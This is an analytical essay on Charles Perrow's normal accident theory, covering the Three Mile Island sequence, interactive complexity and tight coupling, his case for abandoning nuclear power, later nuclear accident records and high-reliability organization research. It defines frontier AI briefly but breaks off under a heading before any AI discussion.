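# Normal accident theory's case for abandoning unsafe technologies, and whether it applies to frontier AI

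## What a normal accident is

Normal accident theory is an account in organizational sociology of why certain technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Charles Perrow (1925–2019), an American sociologist who spent most of his career at Stony Brook and Yale, set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies*, which he updated in 1999. He ended the book by sorting technologies into those that society should abandon, those it should restrict, and those it can tolerate and improve. He put nuclear weapons and nuclear power in the first group. Whether that reasoning extends to today's most capable AI systems depends a good deal on what he meant by "normal accident", which is narrower than the phrase suggests.

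Perrow came to the subject in 1979, when he wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Until then he had mostly explained organizations by who held power in them. He recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that he quickly decided the explanation for this accident lay in how the plant's parts connected rather than in power.

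### Three Mile Island, step by step

A reactor of the Three Mile Island type has two separate loops of water. Water in the primary loop runs under high pressure through the core and carries heat from it to a steam generator. There the heat boils water in the secondary loop, and the steam drives the turbine. If the secondary loop stops, the core loses its normal way of getting rid of heat.

The secondary loop of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. Piccard's (2011) review *Normal Accidents* retells the sequence from Perrow's book. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from seals in the unit that purifies the secondary water, a false signal followed, and two pumps shut down. The turbine then tripped, as designed. None of this would have alarmed an experienced crew. One operator later testified that trouble with the same purifying unit had already tripped the plant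 twice.

Emergency pumps started up to supply the steam generator from a backup tank. The operator checked that they were running, and they were, but they were pumping against two closed valves, which workers had shut during maintenance two days before and never reopened. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown this, and nobody noticed for eight minutes. The lapse may have been less negligent than it sounds. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, points out that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and that its staff expected one or two to be out of position at times for no good reason.

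Heat now built up in the primary loop, and pressure with it. In the official narrative, which the watchdog group behind TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reprints, the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal, and a relief valve opened to let some coolant out. That valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank half full of water and half full of steam that cushions pressure changes in the loop. The reactor shut itself down as well: control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. (The leftover products of fission go on giving off heat for days, so a core needs cooling long after the reaction has stopped.)

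The relief valve should have closed once the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, according to TMIA, some 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity. The light on the control panel showed the valve as closed because it registered only the command to the valve, not the valve's position. The plant had recently added the light, which Perrow calls a "parsimonious" remedy, because the same valve had failed before, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open. An operator who believed the light was therefore relying on the instrument the plant had installed for this situation. Readings from the drain pipe were not a reliable cross-check because the valve had been leaking for weeks.

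The four failures were the lost feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. By Piccard's account, all four happened within the first thirteen seconds. Perrow (2001), in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, adds that three had happened before and that the crew could easily have handled any one alone.

The operators then throttled back the high-pressure injection pumps, which had begun to force cold water into the primary loop. Investigators blamed the operators for this decision, which in hindsight deprived the core of water. But no instrument measured the water level in the core, so they went by the level in the pressurizer, which was high and rising. If a pressurizer fills completely (operators say it "goes solid"), it loses its cushion of steam, and a shock wave in the plumbing can then break a pipe. Standard procedure was to cut back injection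 before that happened.

There is decent evidence that this was more than an excuse. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also throttled the injection pumps. Their reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, and they found the valve before the core was damaged. Some experts at Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, and at least one at the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shared the fear of going solid. After Three Mile Island the company told operators to keep the pumps on. Perrow reports that the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and that the company then moved back towards the old ones. It is hard to fault the night shift for following the rule it had when experts could not settle on the right one after months of thought.

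Over half the core melted. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel later exploded inside the containment building, producing about half the pressure the building was designed to withstand. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls the accident the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power, but reports only small radioactive releases and no detectable health effects. The accident was worse than Perrow knew when he first built a theory on it in his 1981 article, because he believed then that the core had been damaged but had not melted.

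The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island and Perrow agreed on most of these facts but drew different conclusions. The commission found human, institutional and mechanical failures, and held that poorly trained operators had turned a minor incident into a serious one. In the physics press, AIP reported this finding under the headline *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion from the book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The accident would have stayed small if the operators had left the pumps alone, but the commission and Perrow disagreed over whether anyone in the control room could have known to do so.

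A more awkward fact for Perrow is that an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority named Michelson had foreseen the Three Mile Island accident. His memo describing its dynamics, including the throttling of the pumps, reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock and Wilcox the following April. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox who had studied Davis-Besse also pressed for a warning to all plants, but their memo was still circulating within the company when the accident happened. Perrow answers that utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, and that a warning stands out from the rest only once people know what it was a warning of. That seems right about how organizations work, but it stretches the word "unforeseen" to cover accidents that an outside engineer had worked out on paper.

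### Component failures and system failures

Perrow classifies accidents by how the failures connect. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence that designers had foreseen. In a normal accident, which he also calls a "system accident", several failures interact in a way that designers did not foresee and that operators cannot understand in time. Neither the number of failures nor the amount of harm determines which kind it is. In 1976 a chemical reactor at Seveso in Italy exploded and spread dioxin over the neighbouring community. Perrow counts Seveso as a component failure accident because the company knew what the plant could release.

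Normal accidents are a small share of reported events. Piccard gives Perrow's estimates for American nuclear plants. Of roughly 3,000 event reports a year, about 90 percent concern incidents, in which the trouble stays within a single part or unit. The other 10 percent concern accidents, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those are system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all too small for anyone outside the industry to hear of.

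Most of the famous disasters also fall outside the category. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* were not truly system accidents, since designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. The reviewer of *Normal Accidents* for MIT Technology Review (2000) thought instead that all four had borne out Perrow's warnings perfectly. By 2012 Perrow had stated explicitly that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to play safe, but the failures interact anyway. He excluded Fukushima on that ground.

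Three Mile Island fits that stricter definition badly. Perrow's 1981 article reports that the plant had taken three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service two weeks before the accident, in violation of federal rules. In 2001 he conceded that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he was alarmed by the thought that one would have happened eventually even if they had. The case for inevitability therefore rests less on the record of Three Mile Island than on an argument about the kind of system it was, and that argument needs two further concepts.

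### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system affect one another through unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible sequences. Perrow contrasts these complex interactions with linear ones, which follow the expected order of production or are at least easy to see. A complicated process can still be linear. In the transcript of the 1999 edition in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), Perrow describes the production of F-16 fighter planes as "anything but simple, though it is linear". A crane dropping its load on a boiler is also a linear interaction, because the operator can see what is about to happen even though nobody planned it.

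Perrow's standard example of a linear system is an assembly line, since a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant often uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. That saves fuel, but if the heat exchanger fails, both stages go wrong together and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed up. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault disables several things at once. Perrow's other sources of complexity are feedback loops, controls that affect one another, instruments that measure something only indirectly (as with the core's water level) and processes that nobody fully understands.

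Parts of a system can also interact in ways no designer intended simply because they are close together. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to open where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where it warmed and thinned, then leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

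All of this is a matter of degree. Even in the most complex systems, most interactions are linear. Piccard puts the share at perhaps 90 percent in complex systems, compared with 99 percent in linear ones.

Tight coupling is the absence of slack, so that a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can intervene. According to Perrow, the signs are that the process can't wait, its steps must come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or people. Any buffer or substitute has to be designed in from the start, because there will be no time to improvise one. The reactor at Three Mile Island was tightly coupled even by the industry's standards. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with the 15 or 30 minutes Perrow gives for other firms' designs.

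Perrow's 1981 article used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near synonyms. The book separates them, and its examples show that a system can have one property without the other. A university is complex because students, departments, research and outside funders affect one another in ways nobody planned. But it is loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so its failures are easy to understand but may be impossible to stop.

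Perrow plotted these two properties against each other, with interactions ranging from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. Some of his entries are shown below.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, recombinant DNA, aircraft, space missions |
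| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research and development firms, government agencies with many goals |

Normal accidents happen to systems in the top right cell, which are both complex and tightly coupled. Nuclear plants sit near its extreme corner. Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another) is also in this cell because a new organism may interact with its surroundings in ways that nobody can trace. If a system is complex but not tightly coupled, people have time to deal with the surprises it produces. Failures spread quickly in a tightly coupled system that isn't complex, but they follow paths that designers could have planned for.

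Perrow assigned these positions by judgement, and a system's position can change. He thinks better separation rules and dedicated routes made air traffic control less tightly coupled, and he even allows that engineers may in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. Systems can also move the other way. In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, hurrying to catch a tide, took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands at full speed and ran aground. Perrow comments that commercial pressure had moved the ship towards the complex and tightly coupled cell by bringing hazards closer and using up the slack.

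### How safety devices cause accidents

Perrow argues that adding safeguards to prevent these accidents creates new risks, because each safeguard is another part that can fail and brings new connections with it. In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan partly melted because a piece of zirconium broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant. A safety committee had insisted on the piece as an extra safety feature, and it did not appear on the blueprints. Perrow classes Fermi as a component failure accident, so it illustrates the danger of safety devices but not the whole theory. A short circuit in a safety device also drained the power of a Ranger moon probe before it arrived.

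Safety measures also caused problems at Three Mile Island. The misleading light was a safety improvement. A backup system for cooling the reactor leaked so badly that the supervisor did not trust it, and he decided to vent radioactive gas partly because he worried about having to use it. A Babcock and Wilcox official who thought that a gauge for the core's water level would make other problems worse resisted even that obvious fix.

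Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's point about backups but reject the conclusion he drew from it. They say that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and that it is among the least effective. Engineers can also make a system simpler by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one, removing needless connections or adding slack. I think they are right that Perrow's argument doesn't show that safety work must always add complexity. Perrow also lists complete redesign as an alternative to abandonment. His argument still supports the narrower claim that adding layers of protection may not help, and can do harm, when the dangerous process is itself complex and hurried.

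### What "normal" means

Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in a system, not as "a statement of frequency". In the book, he compares them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He describes system accidents as uncommon, even rare, because the failures have to coincide in a particular way.

An accident can be both rare and close to inevitable. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious normal accident in any year. Over 30 years, its chance of having one is about 3 percent. Among a hundred such plants, the chance of at least one accident over the same period is about 95 percent. If the annual chance per plant were one in a million, the figure for the hundred plants would drop to about 0.3 percent, and an accident would be close to inevitable only over periods much longer than anyone plans for. The theory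 doesn't include such a rate. Perrow did estimate one in 1981, when he expected about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years, but he extrapolated it from the industry's record rather than deriving it from complexity and coupling.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Developers train these systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. In training, computers use large amounts of data and practice tasks to adjust a vast number of numerical settings until the system's outputs score well. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running code or sending messages, with little human supervision. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

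## How Perrow gets from inevitable accidents to abandonment

Perrow meant his theory to guide policy as well as to explain accidents. He thought that people in power were having more and more systems built that could cause a catastrophe, and that trying harder to run them safely would not be enough. His argument for giving some of them up has six steps:

1. In a complex system, failures combine in ways that nobody planned for. The people closest to the trouble are best placed to understand it, so they need the freedom to act on their own judgement.
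2. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads too fast for improvisation. Operators need to carry out prescribed steps at once, under central control.
3. No organization can give its operators this freedom and impose this discipline at the same time.
4. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a normal accident sooner or later, however hard people try to prevent one.
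5. In some of these systems, an accident could harm people on an enormous scale, including bystanders and people not yet born.
6. If that potential is high, and society can get the benefits in another way or go without them at a bearable cost, it should abandon the technology.

The last step is a judgement about which risks are worth taking, while the earlier steps are claims about organizations and machines. Someone could accept all of Perrow's sociology and still reject the judgement, or think a technology isn't worth its risks without holding any view on complexity and coupling.

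### The centralization dilemma

The operators at Three Mile Island followed standard procedure, which was wrong that night. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says the whole core could have melted but for the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. This supports letting people at the plant think for themselves. But a nuclear plant can't have every shift improvising, because an operator who departs from the prescribed sequence may upset other parts of the plant before anyone knows what the change will do.

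Systems with only one of the two properties escape this problem. Central control suits a dam, and a university's departments can mostly run themselves.

Perrow found the same conflict in the American space programme. In Project Mercury, which launched the first American astronauts, the designers ranked at the top, the ground controllers in the middle and the astronaut at the bottom. Alan Shepard could work the thrusters that kept his capsule from tumbling and press an abort button, but the designers had left him little else to do because automatic systems react faster than people. According to *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, each mysterious fault sharpened the dispute over who should be in control.

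Perrow's evidence that no organization can combine central and local control is too weak to support his argument. After going through the cases, he wrote that "we could not find a way to have both", which does not prove that no way exists. By 2001 he was calling the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible". He also noticed that designers and managers like to keep power at the centre, and that risky systems mostly erred towards central control. Some of the trouble may therefore come from managers' preferences, which an organization could change. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious failures, list simultaneous central and local control among the features that keep them safe. Dulac and colleagues think this list oversimplifies the engineering.

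Still, Perrow's argument could rest on a weaker premise. If no part of a system is perfect, and designers can't foresee every way in which failures will combine, then some accidents will happen even under good management. The dilemma mainly helps him answer the objection that a better-run company would have avoided the accident. It also explains why he was wary of making organizations highly centralized and authoritarian. Doing so might prevent some accidents, but he thought the drawbacks of extracting obedience eventually outweigh the benefits.

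### The policy chart

Perrow's recommendations come from a second chart, separate from the one for complexity and coupling. Its horizontal axis is net catastrophic potential, which combines the potential for normal accidents with the potential for component failure accidents. Its vertical axis is the cost of alternatives, meaning what society would lose by getting the benefits in another way or doing without them. He then drew curves that divide the chart into three classes. Piccard lists these examples:

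| Class | Position on the chart | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, low cost of alternatives | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| Restrict | Somewhat less potential for catastrophe, somewhat costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, recombinant DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low catastrophic potential, high cost of alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highway safety |

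Perrow's measure of catastrophe depends on who gets hurt. He distinguishes operators (first-party victims), passengers and other users (second-party), bystanders (third-party), and fetuses and future generations (fourth-party). He thinks each successive group generally has more people at risk, receives less compensation, and knows less about the risk. For the chart, he ignored operators and counted an accident to passengers as a catastrophe if it killed more than 100. Leaving out operators helps explain why mining, which mostly kills miners, can be in the mildest class.

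Nuclear plants and nuclear weapons scored highest because they could kill or injure very large numbers of bystanders and people in future generations. Perrow also believed society could do without them, since it could turn to solar power or safe coal-fired plants. Ships were harder to do without, but owners and governments could make them safer with considerable effort. Recombinant DNA could do as much harm as nuclear power, but its possible benefits were great enough to justify some risk. Perrow thought the systems in the mildest class partly corrected themselves and needed only modest improvements.

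Perrow expected accidents at chemical plants to kill bystanders in the hundreds, not the thousands. In December 1984, about six months after the book came out, a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. By his own measure, that should have moved chemical plants much closer to the dangerous end of the chart. Instead, he took Bhopal as evidence that catastrophes are hard to have. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential, but other conditions were missing each time. A release is that deadly only if the wind is right and many people live nearby in flimsy housing and get no warning.

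A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, titled *Normal Accidents*, found the economic side of the scheme "vague and superficial". Perrow called the balancing "impressionistic". He conceded that giving up nuclear power would cause serious economic dislocation, but thought this might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area. The reviewer also objected that he left ordinary pollution out of his count of victims. Perrow excluded it because his subject was accidents, and a coal plant emits smoke by design. That is reasonable in a theory of accidents, but a decision about whether to replace reactors with coal plants should take pollution into account.

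### Inevitability is not enough

Chemical and nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expects normal accidents in both. Yet he would keep chemical plants and abandon nuclear ones. The inevitability of accidents can't explain that difference.

Suppose each system of some type has a probability p of a serious accident in any year. It gets through the year without one with probability 1 − p. If there are N such systems, and they run for T years, they must get through NT system-years in all. Assuming that accidents are independent and p stays constant, the chance of at least one accident is

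1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

If each reactor's annual chance of an accident, p, is 1 in 10,000, then 440 reactors running for 30 years (13,200 reactor-years) have about a 73 percent chance of at least one accident. If p is 1 in a million, that chance is about 1.3 percent. The values of p and the 30-year period are illustrative, but 440 is roughly the number of power reactors in the world.

For any p above zero, the chance of at least one accident approaches 100% if the systems run for long enough. This is true of dams as well as reactors, and of component failure accidents as well as normal accidents. Complexity and tight coupling matter because they may keep p from falling below some level, which Perrow never specifies.

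The formula also leaves out harm. Someone deciding whether to keep the technology needs at least three more quantities: the chance that an accident becomes a catastrophe, the damage a catastrophe would do, and the cost of the alternatives. Engineers can reduce the first two without preventing any accidents. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting everything that might sink the ship. The containment building at Three Mile Island, which withstood the hydrogen explosion, served a similar purpose.

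Even with all these numbers, people would have to decide how much risk to accept. Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific" because they involve moral and political judgements as well as facts. Perrow would have agreed, but he went further and argued that on these questions the public's fears could be a better guide than the experts' calculations.

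### Public dread as evidence

Most risk experts of the time would have rejected Perrow's verdict on nuclear power because, by their counts, it had killed very few people. He replied that they had chosen the wrong problem. In the 1999 edition, he defines an expert as someone who solves problems faster and better than others but is more likely to choose the wrong problem. Perrow wanted to ask what a rare catastrophe would do to whole communities and the land they live on, rather than compare deaths per megawatt as a specialist in counting would.

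He drew his evidence from surveys by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in which experts and members of the public rated thirty activities on characteristics such as how voluntary, familiar or catastrophic their risks were. The two groups largely agreed about these characteristics but disagreed about how risky each activity was overall. The experts' overall ratings mostly followed death statistics. The best predictor of the public's ratings was a cluster of characteristics that the researchers called "dread risk". It included lack of control, high catastrophic potential, an unfair distribution of risks and benefits (including passing risks on to future generations), and a belief that the risks were growing and hard to reduce.

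Perrow thought this cluster resembled his own account of normal accidents. People who dread nuclear power are sceptical of human-made systems and care about what an accident would do to social bonds, and he considered both sound reasons for dread. An average count of deaths doesn't capture the damage to social bonds. Fifty deaths in a town of a hundred destroy the community, while fifty scattered across a state on a holiday weekend do not.

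He also defended the public's distrust of the experts' probabilities. If experts predict one serious accident in 300 years, and one happens early on, it's reasonable to wonder whether it is the first of many. The formula supports his point. Suppose a risk model puts p at one in a million, but there is a one in ten chance that the true figure is one in 10,000. Over the same 13,200 reactor-years, the chance of an accident is then about 8.5 percent rather than 1.3 percent, and most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

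Experts have been wrong by more than that. Piccard recalls that Richard Feynman, while investigating the loss of the *Challenger*, found that managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure on a shuttle flight at about one in 100,000 or lower. Engineers who worked with the equipment put it at around one in 100 or 200. But the better estimate in this case came from other experts, not the public.

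Using dread as evidence also risks counting catastrophic potential twice, because it is part of dread and already has its own axis on Perrow's chart. Piccard also quotes Perrow as saying that society should avoid a technology that raises fears, even mistaken ones, because "unreasonable fears are nevertheless real fears". Fear is a harm, but if it alone were decisive, people could condemn a technology without learning anything about its effects, and they could overlook a familiar technology that kills many people without frightening them.

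### Two different grounds for abandonment

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Flooding knocked out the emergency power needed to cool the reactors, and three cores melted. In two articles about the accident that year, Perrow argued against nuclear power on different grounds from those in his book.

Perrow's *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011), published three weeks after the accident, lists what had gone wrong before the wave arrived. Engineers had planned for waves of at most 10.5 feet and thought the plant was safe on a 13-foot cliff. The wave was between 30 and 46 feet high. The backup generators were reportedly in a basement that could flood. A member of the Japanese parliament had raised concerns about tsunamis with Tepco, the plant's owner, at least 20 times in 2003. Tepco had also had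 scandals over falsified data and unreported accidents. None of this involves small failures interacting in a way nobody could have foreseen.

Perrow's second article, *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), is about politics as much as engineering. He argues that private owners have an incentive to resist regulation and often the power to do so. In Japan, the nuclear safety regulator answered to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In the United States, Perrow reports, the NRC sharply increased its inspections after some embarrassing near misses, then cut them back when Senator Pete Domenici threatened to halve its budget.

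His favourite example is a Union Carbide chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia. Federal inspectors declared it safe shortly after the Bhopal disaster. Nine months later, a similar leak at the plant put some 135 people in hospital, and the inspectors returned and called it "an accident waiting to happen". The company promised to store only small amounts of the toxic gas but soon went back to storing it in bulk. In 2008, under a new owner, an explosion at the plant killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000 gallons of the gas.

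Perrow concludes in the second article that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist", since no human effort can make them safe. But his examples mostly concern people who did not make the effort. He runs together two grounds for abandonment:

- The structural ground is that even an excellent operator can't prevent every accident in a complex, tightly coupled system.
- The political ground is that actual operators and regulators will not be excellent, because profit, lobbying and wishful thinking get in the way.

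In the formula, structure sets the lowest value p could reach, and politics determines how far above it p stays. The two also interact. Perrow points out in *Accidents, Normal* that production pressure causes more small failures, which then have more chances to combine.

The record supports the political ground better than the structural one. Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima were the worst accidents Perrow discusses, and he says none of them was a normal accident. (In his 2011 abstract he treated Fukushima as an example of what normal accidents lead to, but a year later he was excluding it.) The political ground can therefore count against a system that isn't especially complex, or one whose accidents are all component failures.

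However, political failures vary between countries and can change. Perrow says that European nuclear plants, which are mostly state-run, appear safer than privately owned ones in the United States and Japan. He recommends moving safety regulation out of the ministries that promote nuclear power, and he notes that dispersing Fukushima's six reactors would have cost little. If such reforms work, they support restricting or improving the technology rather than abandoning it. To justify abandonment on political grounds, he would have to show that reform is likely to fail almost everywhere or that a single failure anywhere is intolerable. The second claim is plausible for nuclear weapons but harder to defend for nuclear power.

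### Nuclear power as the test

When Perrow began writing about nuclear power, the industry had very little experience with large reactors. At the time of Three Mile Island, it had about 500 reactor-years of operation, fewer than 35 of them from reactors of that size. Much more evidence is available now.

Some of it supports him. In a 2016 exchange of letters in Inference, Keith Baverstock, a critic of nuclear power, put the worldwide total at 16,097 reactor-years up to December 2014. Five cores had suffered serious damage by then: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one for every 3,219 reactor-years, or one in about 5,400 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. Both rates are worse than the US design standard of one in 10,000 and the one in 20,000 that a US government study calculated in 1975. At Baverstock's rate of one in 3,219, the chance of at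 least one more damaged core in 13,200 reactor-years is about 98 percent.

*Fukushima* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2011) likewise concludes that severe accidents have been much more frequent than risk models predicted. One reason it gives is that the models account poorly for a single event, such as a tsunami, that disables several safety systems at once. The formula has the same weakness because it treats three meltdowns caused by one flood as independent.

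These rates are based on only a few accidents, though. If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would still be about a 22 percent chance of three or more accidents in 16,097 reactor-years. Perrow called the nuclear record so small as to be statistically meaningless. That seems too strong, because three accidents would be extremely unlikely if the whole fleet had a rate of one in a million. But we can't learn much from the record about newer plants. Michael Fumento, the journalist Baverstock was criticizing, had written that the best plants now operating achieve about one in a million. Such figures come from the same kind of modelling that went wrong before, so it makes sense to discount them somewhat.

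These accidents have done less harm than Perrow feared. Three Mile Island had no detectable health effects, and Fumento wrote in 2016 that as far as anyone knew, radiation from Fukushima had killed nobody. Chernobyl did kill people, but coal kills people without a catastrophe at a power station. Fumento mentions a mine disaster in China that killed 1,549 people in 1942, and the slag heap that buried part of the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, killing 116 children and 28 adults. He also cites a study in which nuclear and solar power had caused fewer deaths than any other energy source.

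A proper comparison would count deaths per unit of electricity, including deaths from air pollution, which are much less visible than mining disasters. Germany has come close to running that comparison. After Fukushima, it shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate the effects. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. They put the social cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from the increased risk of death from air pollution. A 2019 working paper by Jarvis and colleagues had given about $12 billion, so the estimate is sensitive to method, but the published figures are still large.

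They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. Baverstock cites an estimate by France's radiation protection institute that a nuclear accident in France would cost €430 billion, about a fifth of annual output. As a rough calculation, suppose Germany closed ten reactors, each with a one in 3,219 chance per year of an accident that expensive. Closing them would avoid an expected loss of about €1.3 billion a year, less than half the lowest estimate of the phase-out's annual cost. These assumptions favor the phase-out, because they use the worse of the two historical rates and treat every damaged core as a national disaster. To break even, the average accident would have to cost about €1 trillion at the low end of the estimates for the phase-out, and about €2.6 trillion at the high end.

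Perrow's best reply is that an average of past accidents leaves out the worst one, which hasn't happened yet. Rare extremes can account for most of a technology's expected harm. He argued for considering what could happen as well as what is likely, which the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking. He thought a serious nuclear accident could contaminate large areas for as long as a century, and a yearly count of deaths would miss most of that loss. Fukushima came closer to such an outcome than the death toll suggests. According to Baverstock, the wind happened to carry about 80 percent of the fallout out to sea. He also reports that Japan's prime minister was advised that he might have to evacuate 30 million people from Tokyo, probably because officials feared a fire in the stored spent fuel.

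An accident that emptied Tokyo could easily cost several trillion euros, so this reply might reverse the result, but only if accidents that large made up a substantial share of all core damage. None of the five damaged cores led to one. A worst-case comparison must also include the alternative's worst case. Perrow's exclusion of ordinary pollution leaves out smoke and also greenhouse gases, whose harm could also be very large and last for generations.

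The German figures measure the cost of closing working reactors while coal plants were available to replace them, so they don't apply to every country or period. The cost would be lower if a country replaced its reactors with wind and solar power, or closed its coal plants first. The cost of alternatives therefore depends on what would replace the technology at the time, but Perrow's chart gives each technology only one position.

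Perrow may also have generalised too quickly from the reactors he studied to all nuclear power. American companies adapted their reactors from a naval design and scaled them up to save money, which he thought had made them unsafe. He had heard that Canada's reactors were more forgiving, though far less efficient. If slower and more forgiving reactors are possible, his own reasoning favours building those before abandoning nuclear power, although some hazard would remain because any core gives off heat after a shutdown. On the evidence since 1984, nuclear power belongs in the restrict class, or even among the technologies to tolerate and improve. Perrow put it in the abandon class largely because he underestimated what the alternatives would cost.

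## Whether any organization can run such a system safely

Perrow could not find an organization that gave its operators both freedom and discipline. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, thought they had found several.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts did not start out as Perrow's opponents. Their 1987 paper, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, calls the idea that accidents are normal "as well grounded in experience as in theory". But a few American organizations seemed to do complex and hazardous work every day with almost no serious errors. Their group first studied three: air traffic control, Pacific Gas & Electric's electricity grid, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers later studied nuclear power plants too, but the argument with Perrow has mostly been about carriers and air traffic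 control.

### Flight operations at sea

The carriers were the most surprising case. Planes take off and land on a short, moving deck, close to live bombs and to other planes refuelling with their engines running. Many of the sailors are about 20 and new to the work, and almost the whole crew turns over about every forty months. Much of what they need to know isn't written down, and probably nobody in the Navy is familiar with every task.

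The researchers followed two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, through training and across the Pacific. They expected a rigid hierarchy and often saw one, but not during flight operations. Problems on the flight deck develop too fast to send up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the duty to stop flights if he sees a danger. Officers may criticise his judgement later, but they don't punish him for a false alarm, and they often congratulate him in public if he was right. Officers also plan the next day's flights mainly by arguing and bargaining, and someone senior decides only if they reach an impasse.

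This was the Berkeley group's answer to the centralization dilemma. People at the top make some decisions, people on the spot make others, and everyone knows when authority shifts. Constant training keeps this freedom from turning into improvisation. Rochlin and colleagues describe the ship as one gigantic school, in which all but the most junior people are teaching and learning at once. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, added that a strong shared culture lets an organization be both centralized and decentralized, because people with the same habits respond in much the same way without waiting for orders.

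The other practice that the group credited was redundancy, in which a second person or device can catch an error or take over a task. The best example is the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing plane. Four engines below deck control the cables, and separate teams in separate compartments set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming plane. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull out the tailhook, and if it is too light, the plane can roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people elsewhere on the ship may be listening in, and people in two other places repeat the settings aloud. When the *Enterprise* recorded its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, its crews had made about a million settings, and no recorded error in any of them had led to the loss of an aircraft.

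Similar studies produced a list of practices that includes putting safety first and learning from near misses. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned much of the list into five maxims for managers, which *High reliability organizations* sets out. One is to defer to expertise, so that senior executives don't overrule subordinates who know more about the problem.

This performance can slip easily. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the ship had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw a higher risk to people and equipment. They also suspected that a difficult exercise had contributed to the grounding of the *Enterprise* on a rock off San Diego. They warned that the Navy, a "can-do" organization, was reluctant to admit that a ship wasn't ready.

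### Whether the examples answer Perrow

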